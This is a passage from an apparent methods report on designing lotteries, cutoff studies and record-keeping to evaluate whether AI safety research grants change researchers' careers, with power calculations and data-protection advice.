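Partial take-up makes the problem worse. If winning the draw or crossing the cutoff raises the chance of getting a grant by *j*, the difference in average outcomes between the two groups is *j* times the grant's effect on compliers. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/*j*².

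If 90% of winners take the grant and 10% of losers get one later, *j* is 0.8, the factor is 1.56, and the required sample rises from 784 applicants to 1,225. With a jump of 0.6, it rises to about 2,180. With a jump of 0.2, as in the earlier example of a board that overruled borderline scores, it rises to 19,600, before any penalty for using a cutoff.

These increases in the required sample size multiply. In the World Bank's example, a lottery needs 264 people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Replacing the lottery with a cutoff and a bandwidth multiplies that number by about 9. If crossing the cutoff raises the probability of funding by only 60 percentage points, the required sample grows by another factor of 2.8, to 6,568.

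Studying the Alignment Project's shortlist cutoff would enlarge the sample to all 800 applicants, but dilution would also cancel most of the gain in power. With evenly spread scores and no bandwidth, the study could detect a shortlisting effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. But only three in five shortlisted applicants won grants, so even if shortlisting mattered only because it led to a grant, the grant itself would need an effect of about 1.0, only slightly better than the 1.1 for the final decision. Applicants who barely made the shortlist probably had a lower chance of winning than the rest, which would raise the required effect further.

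### A trial that would take 17 years

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through a hypothetical trial at a large British funder of health research. Proposals that passed a quality threshold would be randomly assigned to either a lottery or the usual committee, and the trial would compare how much the projects funded each way eventually benefited patients.

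One power calculation, based on an assumed difference of 0.4 standard deviations and a target of 90% power, gives a required sample of 264 funded studies, 132 from each route. With a success rate of 20%, the funder would need 1,320 applications. At 180 suitable applications a year, allocating the grants would take 7.3 years. The research and its adoption would take about another ten years, so the final results would arrive around year 17.

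(The 180 may be too low. Stafford and colleagues describe one panel that handles 60 suitable applications a year, and then three others. Four such panels would supply 240, and allocation would take 5.5 years.)

A safety funder's own study could take less time than this. The protocol compares two ways of selecting projects, so only funded projects have an outcome, and four-fifths of the applications add nothing to the comparison. A study of whether grants change research direction compares funding with no funding, so the applicants who lose the draw serve as the comparison group. With the same effect size, power and success rate, it would need about 410 applicants in a draw, or 2.3 years of applications at 180 a year. Researchers' topics are also visible within a few years, while a new treatment takes much longer to reach patients.

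### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

An estimate can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, which is 70% of the minimum detectable effect of 2.8 standard errors. In a lottery among the Alignment Project's 101 applicants, the threshold for significance would be 0.40 standard deviations.

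If the true effect is 0.2, any significant positive estimate is at least twice the true effect, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. The study is still unbiased, since its estimates would average 0.2 over many repetitions. The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to the significant estimates.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect the *exaggeration ratio*. They also calculate the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Applying their method to a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations gives these figures:

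| Study | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among 784 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.1 | Almost zero |
| Lottery among 101 | 17% | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Lottery among 40 | 10% | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Cutoff among 101, evenly spread scores | 8% | 0.97 | 4.8 | 9% |

If a funder ran the cutoff study and got a significant result, its estimate of the grants' effect would be, on average, nearly five times the real effect. In about one in eleven such cases, the funder would conclude that grants push people in the opposite direction from the real one.

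Whether a study is small depends on the size of the effect it measures. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by about 1 percentage point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that survey would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

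Published cutoff studies show signs of this problem. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, collected 45 studies from three leading political science journals. Of the main results close to the threshold for significance, 14 fell just above it and 5 just below. When they reanalysed the data they could get, only 22% of the analyses had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and 56% had that power for an effect of 0.5.

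Stommes and colleagues suspect that researchers drop disappointing results or that journals reject them. They found little sign that researchers had hunted for a convenient bandwidth, since the bunching was stronger in studies where software chose the bandwidth. They also cite work that found much less bunching in economics, where data are more plentiful. Political scientists often study elections, which are limited in number, as are safety funders' grant rounds.

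Gelman and Carlin recommend their calculation both before and after a study, but Lakens (2025) points out that Gelman has since described it as mainly a rhetorical tool, not a method to use in practice. It can't correct an estimate, because it requires the true effect, which is what the study is meant to estimate. It is still a good way to see what results a planned study could produce. The funder can remedy the exaggeration by committing in advance to publish the estimate and its confidence interval, whether or not the result is significant.

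### What a null result from one round is worth

If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, the lottery among 101 would still find no significant effect about half the time. An effect of that size would raise safety share by 14 percentage points, which across 60 winners equals the work of about eight full-time safety researchers. A funder that treated the null result as proof of failure could easily close a programme that had this effect.

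It helps to ask how far the result should change the funder's mind. Suppose the funder starts out thinking it equally likely that the effect is zero and that it is 0.2. A study finds nothing significant 95% of the time if the effect is zero. If the effect is 0.2, the lottery among 101 still finds nothing 83% of the time. The probability that the grants do nothing therefore rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.83}=53\%$$

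It would rise to 51% with the cutoff study, making that study almost a waste of effort, and to 83% with a lottery of 784 people.

The confidence interval is more useful than the label "not significant". If the estimate from the 101 applicants were zero, its interval would extend about 14 points either side, so a 30-point effect would be very unlikely but a 10-point effect would still be quite possible. The New Zealand trial's wide intervals should be read the same way.

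The minimum detectable effect can't replace the interval here. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, reports both and warns that the minimum detectable effect describes what a design could detect, not what the data have excluded. If the estimate had been −5 points, the interval would have run from −19 to +9 and excluded a 10-point gain, even though the minimum detectable effect would still have been 20 points.

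Before the study, a funder can set the smallest effect that would justify the cost, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects that large. If that minimum is 10 percentage points of safety share, a lottery with equal groups needs about 190 applicants to rule out an effect that large when the estimate is exactly zero. That is nearly twice as many as the Alignment Project shortlisted.

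## Combining cutoffs, lotteries and several funders

A funder can use a cutoff and a lottery in the same round. In a *tie-breaker design*, it funds the highest scorers, rejects the lowest, draws lots among applicants in the middle, and later analyses all three groups together. It can also pool its results with those of earlier rounds or other funders. Both approaches make smaller effects detectable, but only if extra assumptions hold.

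### Drawing lots in the middle

Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, worked out how much precision the draw adds. Suppose scores run evenly from −1 to 1, half the applicants get grants, and the funder draws lots wherever the score is between −*d* and *d*. The evaluator fits one straight line to the outcomes of funded applicants and another to those of unfunded applicants. Compared with a lottery among everyone, the variance of the estimated effect is

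$$\frac{1}{1-0.75\,(1-d^2)^2}$$

The term after the minus sign is the squared correlation between score and funding, so this is the same 1/(1 − *ρ*²) penalty that applies to cutoff studies. The penalty is 4 for a pure cutoff, about 2.1 when the funder draws lots among the middle 40%, and 1 for a full lottery.

The table shows the formula's results for 100 applicants whose safety shares have a standard deviation of 35 points. The last column includes only applicants in the draw.

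| Share of applicants in the draw | Variance relative to a full lottery | Minimum detectable effect, everyone | Minimum detectable effect, draw only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure cutoff) | 4.0 | 39 points | – |
| 20% | 3.2 | 35 points | 44 points |
| 40% | 2.1 | 29 points | 31 points |
| 60% | 1.4 | 24 points | 25 points |
| 100% | 1.0 | 20 points | 20 points |

With 40 applicants in the draw, adding the other 60 applicants lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 31 points to 29, and even that depends on the lines being straight from the worst application to the best. A funder that draws lots among 40% or more of its applicants might as well treat the draw as its main analysis and the combined analysis as a check. With a 20% draw, the other applicants add much more precision, but the result also depends much more on the lines being straight.

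The draw helps most when the lines are not straight. If the evaluator fits a quadratic curve to each group, Owen and Varian's formulas give a variance at the midpoint of 9 for a pure cutoff and 2.3 for a 40% draw, on the same scale as the table. The variance is lower with the draw because it includes funded and unfunded people at the same scores, while with a pure cutoff the evaluator has to extend each curve to the edge of its data.

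Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, assume no overall shape for the relationship between scores and outcomes and fit lines only near the cutoff, as most economists now do. They prove that a pure cutoff then needs about 2.8 times as many applicants as a tie-breaker to estimate the effect at the cutoff equally well. This result holds for large samples, where the bandwidth (the range of scores used in the fit) is narrow enough to include only applicants in the lottery. In a small pool, the bandwidth would probably extend beyond the lottery, and the estimate would mix applicants whose funding was random with applicants whose scores determined their funding.

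Most safety funders can't fund half their applicants. For a funder with money for 15%, Owen and Varian consider funding the top 10% and choosing half of the next 10% by lottery. Compared with a pure cutoff at 15%, this reduces the variance of a key estimate, how the effect changes with the score, by about 40%. But with 100 applicants, the lottery would include only ten people, and comparing them alone could detect only an effect of about 62 points or more.

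Odds of 0, 50% and 100% are also no longer the best choice in such cases. In *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs*, Li and Owen (2022) show that the most precise design needs only two levels, with one chance of funding below some score and a higher chance above it. This holds when the design must favour high scorers to a given degree and never give a higher score lower odds. A lottery among all fundable proposals has this shape, with a chance of zero below the line. The most precise design may require giving weak proposals some chance, which a safety funder could reasonably refuse to do.

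### What the draw costs

Suppose a grant's effect on safety share rises steadily from zero for the lowest scorer to 20 percentage points for the highest. A funder that gives 50 grants to the top half of 100 applicants then gains the work of 7.5 full-time safety researchers. Drawing lots among the middle 40 applicants moves about ten grants from people just above the midpoint to people just below it, for whom a grant does 4 points less on average. This loses the work of 0.4 researchers, or about 5% of the total. A full lottery would lose 2.5 researchers, a third of the total. The loss is small for a small lottery because it grows with the square of the number of applicants in the lottery.

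If the strongest applicants are already committed to safety, a grant may change their research direction less than other applicants'. Choosing by lottery would then increase the programme's effect on research direction. Owen and Varian give the similar example of free tutoring, which the best students may not need. A funder that also cares about research quality could still lose by passing over better proposals.

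Owen and Varian suggest choosing the smallest draw that reaches some fraction of a full lottery's precision. Reaching half that precision requires a draw among about 43% of applicants.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proves that a funder who knew exactly how scores relate to quality could always do at least as well without randomising. A lottery is therefore worth running only if the funder learns something from it, distrusts the scores, or values some other benefit, such as shorter panel meetings.

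A three-group design also has two cutoffs where a tiny change in score changes an applicant's odds a lot. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) simulated choosing talks from the accepted papers at two machine-learning conferences. Under two existing lottery rules, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of being chosen by more than 30 percentage points. They propose odds that rise in a straight line with the score until they reach 100%. In their example with four candidates and two places, the odds are 0, 20%, 80% and 100%.

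Under Owen and Varian's model, odds that rise this way across the middle 69% of applicants give the same precision as even odds across the middle 40%, and lose the same amount of benefit from funding fewer high scorers. Reviewers would also have less reason to add a point to a favourite's score. But the evaluator has to know every applicant's odds, and explaining them to rejected applicants might be harder than explaining a coin toss.

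### Do scores near the line predict anything?

The loss in quality from using a lottery depends on how much better the higher-scoring proposals really are. Some of the best evidence from machine learning is Wang's comparison of ways to fill extra conference places from 10,625 submissions rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Wang measures success by ranking a paper's citations two years later against those of other submissions from the same year.

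When the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted, choosing the rejected papers with the highest mean scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7). When they equalled 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points. Under three assumptions about the papers with no citation record, the advantage at 10% stayed between 5.1 and 9.9 points.

A lottery among all rejected proposals would probably waste useful information, but a lottery used only to break ties would not. The 10% budget covers roughly 690 papers, so the study compares the top 6% or 7% of rejected papers with the average rejected paper, while a tie-breaking lottery would choose only among papers near the top. Among the 690, the 70 or so with the best scores did about 4 points better than the group's average, but citation ranks vary so much that chance could easily produce a gap of that size among 70 papers.

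*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares borderline and clear rejections at the same conference. Rejected papers that scored within half a point of the median accepted paper had a median of 9 citations, and the other rejected papers had a median of 5. The borderline group's median was 11 when the range was narrowed to a quarter of a point and 10 when it was widened to a full point. Scores therefore distinguished borderline papers from clear rejections, but the exact distance from the line mattered little. The data cover only the 28.8% of rejected papers that appeared in outside records, which were probably better than the rest.

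*Bias at the Borderline* examines ICLR submissions within half a standard deviation of the score at which acceptance and rejection were equally likely. Even within that band, the chance of acceptance rose from about 12% to 86%. A funder that held a lottery across a band this wide would override decisions that its panel doesn't regard as close.

The first two of these studies measure citations, and the third is about acceptance decisions. None shows whether a higher score predicts a bigger change in research direction after a grant. For a funder that cares about citations, the first two support rejecting clearly weak proposals and limiting the lottery to proposals that score near the cutoff.

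### Stacking several rounds

A lottery among applicants near the cutoff includes few people, so one round will rarely be enough. An evaluator can combine several rounds of a cutoff study by centring each round's scores on its cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did with NIH data. *Analysis of Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs or Multiple Scores* (2019) describes software that estimates the effect both at each cutoff and pooled across them.

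The pooled effect is an average of the effects at each cutoff, weighted by the number of applicants near it. Suppose a general call has 30 applicants near its cutoff and an effect of 5 points, while a call for newcomers has 10 applicants near its cutoff and an effect of 25 points. The pooled estimate is 10 points, which is twice the effect for the general call and less than half the effect for newcomers.

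Bertanha (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Design with Many Thresholds*, argues that such an average is meaningful only if the effect is the same at every cutoff, or if the evaluator only wants to know about the people who happened to be near the existing cutoffs. A funder deciding whether to repeat the same mix of calls is in the second case. If it plans to expand the newcomers' call instead, it should look at the separate estimates, even though they are noisier.

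Lotteries are simpler to combine than cutoffs. An evaluator can compare winners with losers within each draw and then average the differences, whether the draws come from separate rounds or from separate groups in one round.

### Five funders with forty applicants each

Suppose five safety funders each draw 20 winners by lottery from 40 borderline applicants, and no one enters more than one draw. Each funder's estimate has a standard error of about 11 points of safety share, so each could detect only effects of 31 points or more. If the grants have the same effect at all five, pooling their estimates divides the standard error by √5, and the minimum detectable effect falls to 14 points.

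The effects probably differ, because one funder may pay students to switch fields while another funds established laboratories. A *random-effects* model allows for this by treating each funder's true effect as a draw from a range of possible effects. If *s* is the standard error of one funder's estimate and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects, the standard error of the average over *K* funders is

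$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{K}}$$

If *τ* is 7 points, the standard error is √((49 + 122.5)/5), or 5.9 points. But an evaluator wouldn't know *τ* and would have to estimate the spread from only five results, which raises the usual multiple of 2.8 to about 3.7.

| Analysis | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One funder alone | 11.1 points | 31 points |
| Five funders, equal effects | 4.9 points | 14 points |
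| Five funders, effects vary by a known 7 points | 5.9 points | 16 points |
| Five funders, spread estimated from the results | 5.9 points | 22 points |

The evaluator can't safely choose the second row just because the five results look alike. The estimates would have a standard deviation of about 11 points by chance even if the true effects were equal, and about 13 if the true effects themselves had a standard deviation of 7. Five results are too few to tell 11 from 13, so the evaluator has to choose between the models based on what the grants are for and who receives them.

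Recruiting more funders is better than enlarging each draw. Starting from the last row, ten funders with 40 applicants each would lower the minimum detectable effect from 22 points to 13. Five funders with 80 applicants each would lower it only to 17, because larger draws don't reduce the variation between funders.

The model also gives each funder a better estimate of its own effect. Suppose one funder's lottery gives an estimate of 30 points and the average across funders is 12. With *τ* at 7 points, the funder's own result gets a weight of 49/(49 + 122.5), or 29%. The combined estimate is about 17 points, which is lower than 30 because the funder's high result was probably due in part to luck.

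### Shared applicants, different scales and a changing field

Many people apply to more than one safety funder. Suppose two funders each draw 20 winners from the same 40 people. On average, ten people win both draws, ten win only the first, ten win only the second, and ten win neither. Suppose also that one grant raises a person's safety share by 20 points and a second adds nothing. All the first funder's winners gain 20 points, but so do half its losers, because they win the other funder's grant. Comparing winners with losers in either draw therefore gives an estimated effect of 10 points, and pooling the two draws gives the same estimate.

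As with other outside funding, the 10-point figure is the right one for a funder setting its own budget. It would badly mislead the two funders if they were deciding together whether to leave the field. For that decision, they would need to compare the 30 people who won at least one grant with the 10 who won none, which gives a difference of 20 points. This comparison requires a single record for each person that covers both draws.

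Scores can also mean different things, even at one institution. Wang notes that ICLR changed the wording attached to its scores in 2022, so the same score was a stricter standard in the early years than later. The 2020 conference allowed only four different scores. Centring scores aligns the cutoffs but does not make a point equivalent across scales. An applicant half a point below the cutoff on a five-point scale may be much weaker than one half a point below on a scale from −5 to +5.

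Evaluators who pool cutoff studies should fit separate lines for each funder and each version of the scoring form. They should also be careful when using several cutoffs to predict the effect of a new one. Bertanha's method for this assumes that a grant has the same effect on applicants with the same score in every round, even if their outcomes without a grant would differ. For that to hold across funders, a 3.5 from one funder's reviewers would have to describe the same kind of applicant as a 3.5 from another's. A pure lottery avoids this problem because evaluators don't need to compare scores across funders.

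Changes in the field are harder to handle. A grant might have moved newcomers by 20 points when there were few other ways into safety research, and by only 6 points once companies were hiring many safety researchers. An equal-weight average of the two rounds gives 13 points, which is too high an estimate for planning next year's budget. The evaluator could give recent rounds more weight, but this loses some of the precision gained by pooling. Ten rounds from one funder could produce a precise estimate that no longer applies, so it would be more useful for several funders to run draws in the same year than for one funder to run them for a decade.

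### Randomising the terms or the invitation

A lottery can decide the size of each grant instead of who gets one. A funder could choose its grantees in the normal way and then randomise how much each one gets, for example £60,000 for ten people and £140,000 for another ten. This would suit a funder like Coefficient Giving, which has few rejected applicants to compare with its grantees. It would measure the effect of extra money, but not the effect of getting a grant at all.

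Giving a researcher a large grant instead of a small one probably affects their work less than giving them a grant instead of nothing, so the effect is harder to detect. In the survey experiment behind *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, changing a hypothetical grant's size or length by 15% to 30% changed the chance that a researcher would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. One of the strategies was to pursue projects less related to current work. If 20% of researchers would choose it anyway, a real trial would need about 12,500 grants to detect a 2-point change. At the median grant of $300,000, that would cost nearly $4 billion. Myers and Tham, who ran the survey, used hypothetical grants partly because a field experiment would have been too expensive.

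A larger difference between grants, such as one year of salary against three, is more likely to show an effect. The evaluator should measure both groups on the same date, well after the longer grants have ended. Measuring at 18 months would compare people still doing the work their grants pay for with people whose grants ended six months earlier.

Randomising invitations to apply is far cheaper per person than the other draws, and it is the only one that can measure the application effect. But in the earlier example, invitations raised average safety share by only 1 point across everyone invited. To detect an effect that small, the funder would need a list of about 7,000 people and would invite half of them, if the standard deviation among researchers new to safety is 15 points. Such a list is feasible in machine learning, as ICLR alone received 11,663 submissions in 2025, according to *Catalyst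 Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*. The larger expense would be reviewing the extra applications, about 350 at the example's response rate.

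## The records a funder must keep

All of these designs depend on details that staff have to record at the time, for rejected applications as well as funded ones. In 2032 an evaluator can look up what an applicant has published and where they work, but not what a reviewer thought before the panel met in 2027 or how much money the fund expected to have that week.

### One record for each application

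The table below shows a completed record for an invented applicant to an invented safety fund with £3 million. The fund spent £2 million on the 22 top-ranked applications. It kept the remaining £1 million for ten grants of up to £100,000 each, to be awarded by lottery among the next 24 applications.

| Item | Invented entry | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | ORCID iD (a permanent number for a researcher) and the fund's own code, A-143 | Finds later papers without relying on names |
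| Earlier applications | Revised version of one rejected in 2026 | Links every attempt by the same person |
| Amount requested | £85,000 | Shows where the money would have run out |
| Scores before discussion | R04: 3.9, R11: 4.2, R17: 2.8 | Gives each reviewer's independent view |
| Scores after discussion | R04: 3.9, R11: 3.8, R17: 3.1 | Shows what the meeting changed |
| Final rank | 49 of 140 | Gives the distance from each cutoff |
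| Budget line before decisions | Set on 3 May: £2 million by rank, then ten grants by draw from the next 24 | Shows whether staff moved the line for someone |
| Overrides | 7 June: programme director added it to the draw, as the only proposal on its topic | Separates staff choices from scores |
| Forecasts | 60% likely to be in safety in June 2032 if offered a grant, 45% if not | Lets a draw test the fund's judgement |
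| Draw | 25 entrants, odds 40%, seed 071926, won | Supplies the weights and lets anyone rerun the draw |
| Offer | Made 14 June, declined 2 July | Separates winning from being paid |
| Other funding later | Two-year fellowship from another safety funder | Shows what the comparison is really between |

The seed is the number that starts a computer's random sequence, so the same seed, program and list of entrants always produce the same winners. The fund should take the seed from a public source, such as a national lottery result, after the list of entrants has closed. Otherwise, staff could try several seeds and keep the one that picked the winners they wanted.

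The director's override does not harm a lottery study, because it came before the draw and the log records the correct odds. In a cutoff study at rank 46, where the draw was supposed to end, the override would count as an out-of-order decision.

A fund that marks applications only "paid" or "not paid" would file winners who decline their grants with the losers. Suppose eight of the ten winners stay in safety research, including two who declined their grants, and six of the 15 losers stay. The true difference is 80% minus 40%, or 40 points. If the two decliners are counted as losers, six of eight winners and eight of 17 losers stay, and the difference falls to 28 points. In their NIH fellowship figures, Jacob and Lefgren likewise grouped people who declined an award with people whom staff passed over.

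Each reviewer should keep one code across all applications. In the conference data that Wang studied, each reviewer had a new alias for every paper, so it was impossible to correct for harsh or generous reviewers.

The scores from before the discussion matter because a panel that can guess where the funding line will fall might raise a favourite's score above it. In research that Wang reviews, discussion moved about one application in ten across the likely funding line, more often down than up. If the fund has kept the earlier scores, an evaluator can use them for a fuzzy cutoff study.

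### What the NIH files left out

The NIH gives each applicant a unique number, so Jacob and Lefgren could follow people's later NIH grants exactly. Papers were much harder to match to applicants, because the publication database listed only surnames and initials, and 1,662 people named Smith had applied to the NIH. Jacob and Lefgren therefore kept only applicants whose surname belonged to ten or fewer NIH applicants, which excluded more than half of the applications.

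Even then, a manual check found that 4% of researchers with a unique surname were credited with at least one paper by someone else. The figure rose to 43% among researchers whose surname was shared by ten applicants.

False matches, which credit applicants with a namesake's papers, should be equally common just above and just below a cutoff, so they add noise to an average number of papers but don't bias the comparison. They do shrink the measured effect on yes-or-no outcomes, because an applicant with a false match appears to have published whether or not the grant made a difference. If 10% of the people who leave safety research still appear to be in it because of a namesake's papers, a true effect of 20 points shrinks to 18. Discarding applicants with common names could also leave too few to compare, if a safety fund with 100 applicants lost 55 of them. Asking for an identifier on the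 application form avoids both problems for anyone who has one, and career changers without one can link to a professional profile.

Because the NIH files had no requested amounts for unfunded applications, Jacob and Lefgren placed each cutoff by counting awards, which works well only if applicants request similar amounts. They considered this method an excellent approximation for fellowships and a reasonably good one for research grants.

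Inferring the cutoff from the number of awards could be badly wrong at a small fund. Suppose a fund has £600,000. The applicant ranked third wants £400,000 and the others want £100,000 each. If the board funds applications in strict order, the money runs out after the third. If it skips that one, it can make six grants, to ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. An evaluator who counts awards will then put the cutoff after rank 6, three places lower than strict order would.

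Ginther and Heggeness had to leave out applications beyond the 60th percentile because the NIH did not consistently save their scores in its reporting database. This had little effect on their study, since almost none of those applications were funded. Missing scores would matter more to an evaluator who wanted to run placebo cutoffs among rejected applicants, or to a small fund that needs a wide bandwidth.

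The missing budget lines were a more serious problem. Ginther and Heggeness had no record of them, so they too counted the awards and assumed the budget had allowed that many. By this method, only 37.5% of 701 funding rounds followed the scores exactly, and those rounds contained 10.7% of applicants. They acknowledge that the assumption is false when a budget office adds or removes places after seeing the applications.

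Inferring the cutoff from the number of awards could make some rounds look more arbitrary than they were. Suppose an institute has money for 12 fellowships and funds the top 12 applicants, then finds money for one more and gives it to the applicant ranked 15th. There are now 13 awards, so the inferred cutoff falls after rank 13. The applicant ranked 13th appears to have lost a place to the one ranked 15th, although the original budget covered neither. A dated note of the budget would show that the institute added an award and didn't skip anyone the original budget covered.

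Records of other funding are the hardest to complete, because other organisations hold them. Wang and colleagues checked whether applicants who narrowly missed NIH funding had found money elsewhere by searching for National Science Foundation grant holders with the same names. They found no significant difference between narrow losers and narrow winners over ten years, but they could not check every other funder. A safety fund can ask both winners and losers once a year what other funding they have received.

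### What to settle before anyone knows who won

A funder that keeps perfect records can still mislead itself if it chooses how to analyse them after collecting them. Four measures of research direction, two definitions of safety and two follow-up dates give 16 possible results. If the grants did nothing and the results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was statistically significant at the 5% level, though overlap between the measures would lower that figure.

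The fund should write a plan before it makes any decisions. In its plan, the invented fund might define the main outcome as whether each applicant spends at least half their working time on safety on 1 June 2032, as judged by two assessors who don't know who won the draw. Its main analysis would estimate the intention-to-treat effect of winning. The fund would treat all other results as secondary and commit to publishing the main result even if it is zero.

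The cutoff rule also has to cover tied scores, requests too big for the remaining money, and donations that arrive after the panel has met. For example, the fund could put late donations into the next round, so that nobody can use them to fund a particular applicant who missed the cutoff. Staff can file the plan with a public registry that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework.

Bendiscioli and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the experiment has failed and work out why. In their example, a funder removes applicants' names from the title page to test anonymous review, then discovers that reviewers saw the names elsewhere in the proposals. A safety fund might imagine that its lottery revealed nothing because half the losers got grants elsewhere, or because most of the losers' email addresses had stopped working by 2032. It can prepare for both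 by asking applicants every year about other grants and collecting a second email address not tied to an employer.

Work that counts as safety research in 2027 may be routine engineering by 2032. If the definition of safety research has to change, the assessors should change it before they learn who won grants, and the evaluator should also report the result under the old definition.

### Forecasts that a draw can test

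Every grant decision involves a guess about what the applicant would do without the money, but funders rarely write it down as a number. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (FutureSearch, 2026) gives such numbers for 18 AI safety proposals. An automated forecaster estimated each proposal's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining request, or all of it, and the 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

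Success meant that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a public action requiring real commitment, based on the project's new work. For the campaign group ControlAI, 250 parliamentarians from the European Parliament or G7 countries other than the US had to back its public statements. FutureSearch estimated a 39% chance of this with no donation and 70% with $1 million. For the research group Timaeus, two outside safety groups had to use or extend its methods. FutureSearch estimated that a $589,000 donation would raise the chance of this only from 46% to 49%.

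The forecasts with no donation allow for other funders stepping in, so the difference between the forecasts with and without a donation estimates the effect of one donor's decision, which a lottery also measures. But the estimates can depend heavily on the forecaster. For a third group, the GPAI Policy Lab, FutureSearch's forecaster put the chance without a donation at 11%, and a general-purpose AI agent put it at 28%. That 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected a full donation to add.

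Outcomes at the end of 2028 won't show whether the predicted effects were right, because each proposal will have received only one level of funding. If ControlAI gets its million dollars and reaches 250 signatures, nobody will know whether it would have reached them without the money.

A draw can test such predictions on average. Before the draw, forecasters estimate each entrant's chance of being in safety research five years later, once assuming an offer and once assuming none. The funder can then compare the first set of forecasts with the winners' outcomes and the second with the losers'. If accurate forecasts average 60% with an offer and 45% without, the winners' rate should be about 15 percentage points higher than the losers'.

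With 20 winners and 20 losers in a single draw, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so the fund would have to combine many draws. The most useful test for deciding whom to fund is whether the applicants with the largest predicted gains gained most, but it needs about four times as many people as the combined draws.

The forecasts could also help sooner. Career changers have no earlier papers for an evaluator to adjust for, but the evaluator can adjust for a forecast made before the draw instead. If the forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, this lowers the minimum detectable effect by 13%. At FutureSearch's cost per forecast, two forecasts for each of 100 applicants would cost about $210.

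FutureSearch made its forecasts from web searches, without contacting applicants. It forecast whether others would use a project's work, so a fund would have to write its own questions about what the researchers would do next. The fund could collect forecasts from its reviewers as well as from a machine.

### Consent and confidentiality

To follow rejected applicants for five years, a funder has to keep personal information about them. Under European and UK data protection law, it needs a legal basis for this and has to tell applicants what it plans to do with the information. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove these duties while the funder can still link the codes to people. Consent is one possible basis, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful when the organisation asking for it also awards the money. A funder may do better to rely on another legal basis, with a clear notice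 and an easy way to object, and should take legal advice before applications open.

The application form should include that notice and any request to send surveys. Suppose a fund asks only after a draw with 20 winners and 20 losers, and half of each group stays in safety. Eighteen winners agree to take part, nine of whom stayed. Only ten losers agree, eight of whom stayed, because people who left the field are less interested in helping. Among those who agreed, 50% of winners and 80% of losers stayed, so a grant that had no effect seems to have driven people out. If applicants decide before the draw, their choice can't depend on the result, though some losers may still ignore the later surveys. An early notice might also have removed much of the legal obstacle that the Volkswagen Foundation's evaluators cited.

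Rejected applicants have reasons to want their applications kept private. An engineer at an AI company may not have told the company about applying for money to leave, and a student may not want future employers to know about a rejection. A proposal may also contain an idea that someone else could use.

Removing names does little to protect applicants in a field this small. If a fund sorts 100 applicants into five regions, three career stages and four topics, the 60 combinations hold fewer than two people each on average. Anyone who knows the field could recognise a Norwegian mathematician who works on oversight. Exact paper and citation counts are even easier to trace. FutureSearch's automated web research cost about $3 a proposal, so an outsider could use similar research to try to identify everyone in the file for a few hundred dollars.

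A fund should publish only group results and leave out any group smaller than about five. When it leaves out one group, it also has to withhold a second, or readers could work out the missing result by subtracting the others from the total. Larger programmes can sometimes release more. McKenzie (2017), in *In-Tech Program Impact Evaluation 2016*, archived a documented file from a Polish grant programme with 30 variables on each of 465 applications. Instead of releasing a file like this, a safety fund with 40 people in a draw should let outside researchers analyse its records somewhere secure.

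### The Funder Data Platform

RoRI's *Funder Data Platform* holds data that funders can't make public, such as unsuccessful applications and reviews, and lets approved researchers analyse them in a separate, closed workspace for each project. Each funder controls who sees its data and can give some analysts access to only part of a file. The platform also supplies a legal framework and common formats, so that several funders don't each have to negotiate a contract and define terms such as "rejected".

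Funders can send their data to the platform for preparation and analysis, or prepare and anonymise the data themselves and send only the result. The second option would suit safety funders better, because they would not have to share the proposals. A fund could calculate each applicant's similarity to the call on its own computers and share only that number. Similarly, in RoRI's study of early winners and losers, each funder matched its own applicants to publications and shared only totals and averages for each person.

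Many people in AI safety apply to several funders. If each fund anonymises its data with its own codes, nobody can tell when an applicant rejected by one fund was funded by another. The funds could all run applicants' ORCID iDs through the same scrambling function, so that each applicant gets the same meaningless code at every fund. The function has to use a secret key, held by someone who never sees the applications. Without the key, anybody could scramble a public list of iDs and look for matches.

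The Wellcome Trust first developed the platform, and a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark now runs it with support from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Its partners include the Swiss, Austrian and Norwegian funders, but no specialist AI safety funder. RoRI accepts proposals for new projects, but its current phase ends in 2027, so a fund that starts a five-year follow-up now should keep its own complete copy of the records.

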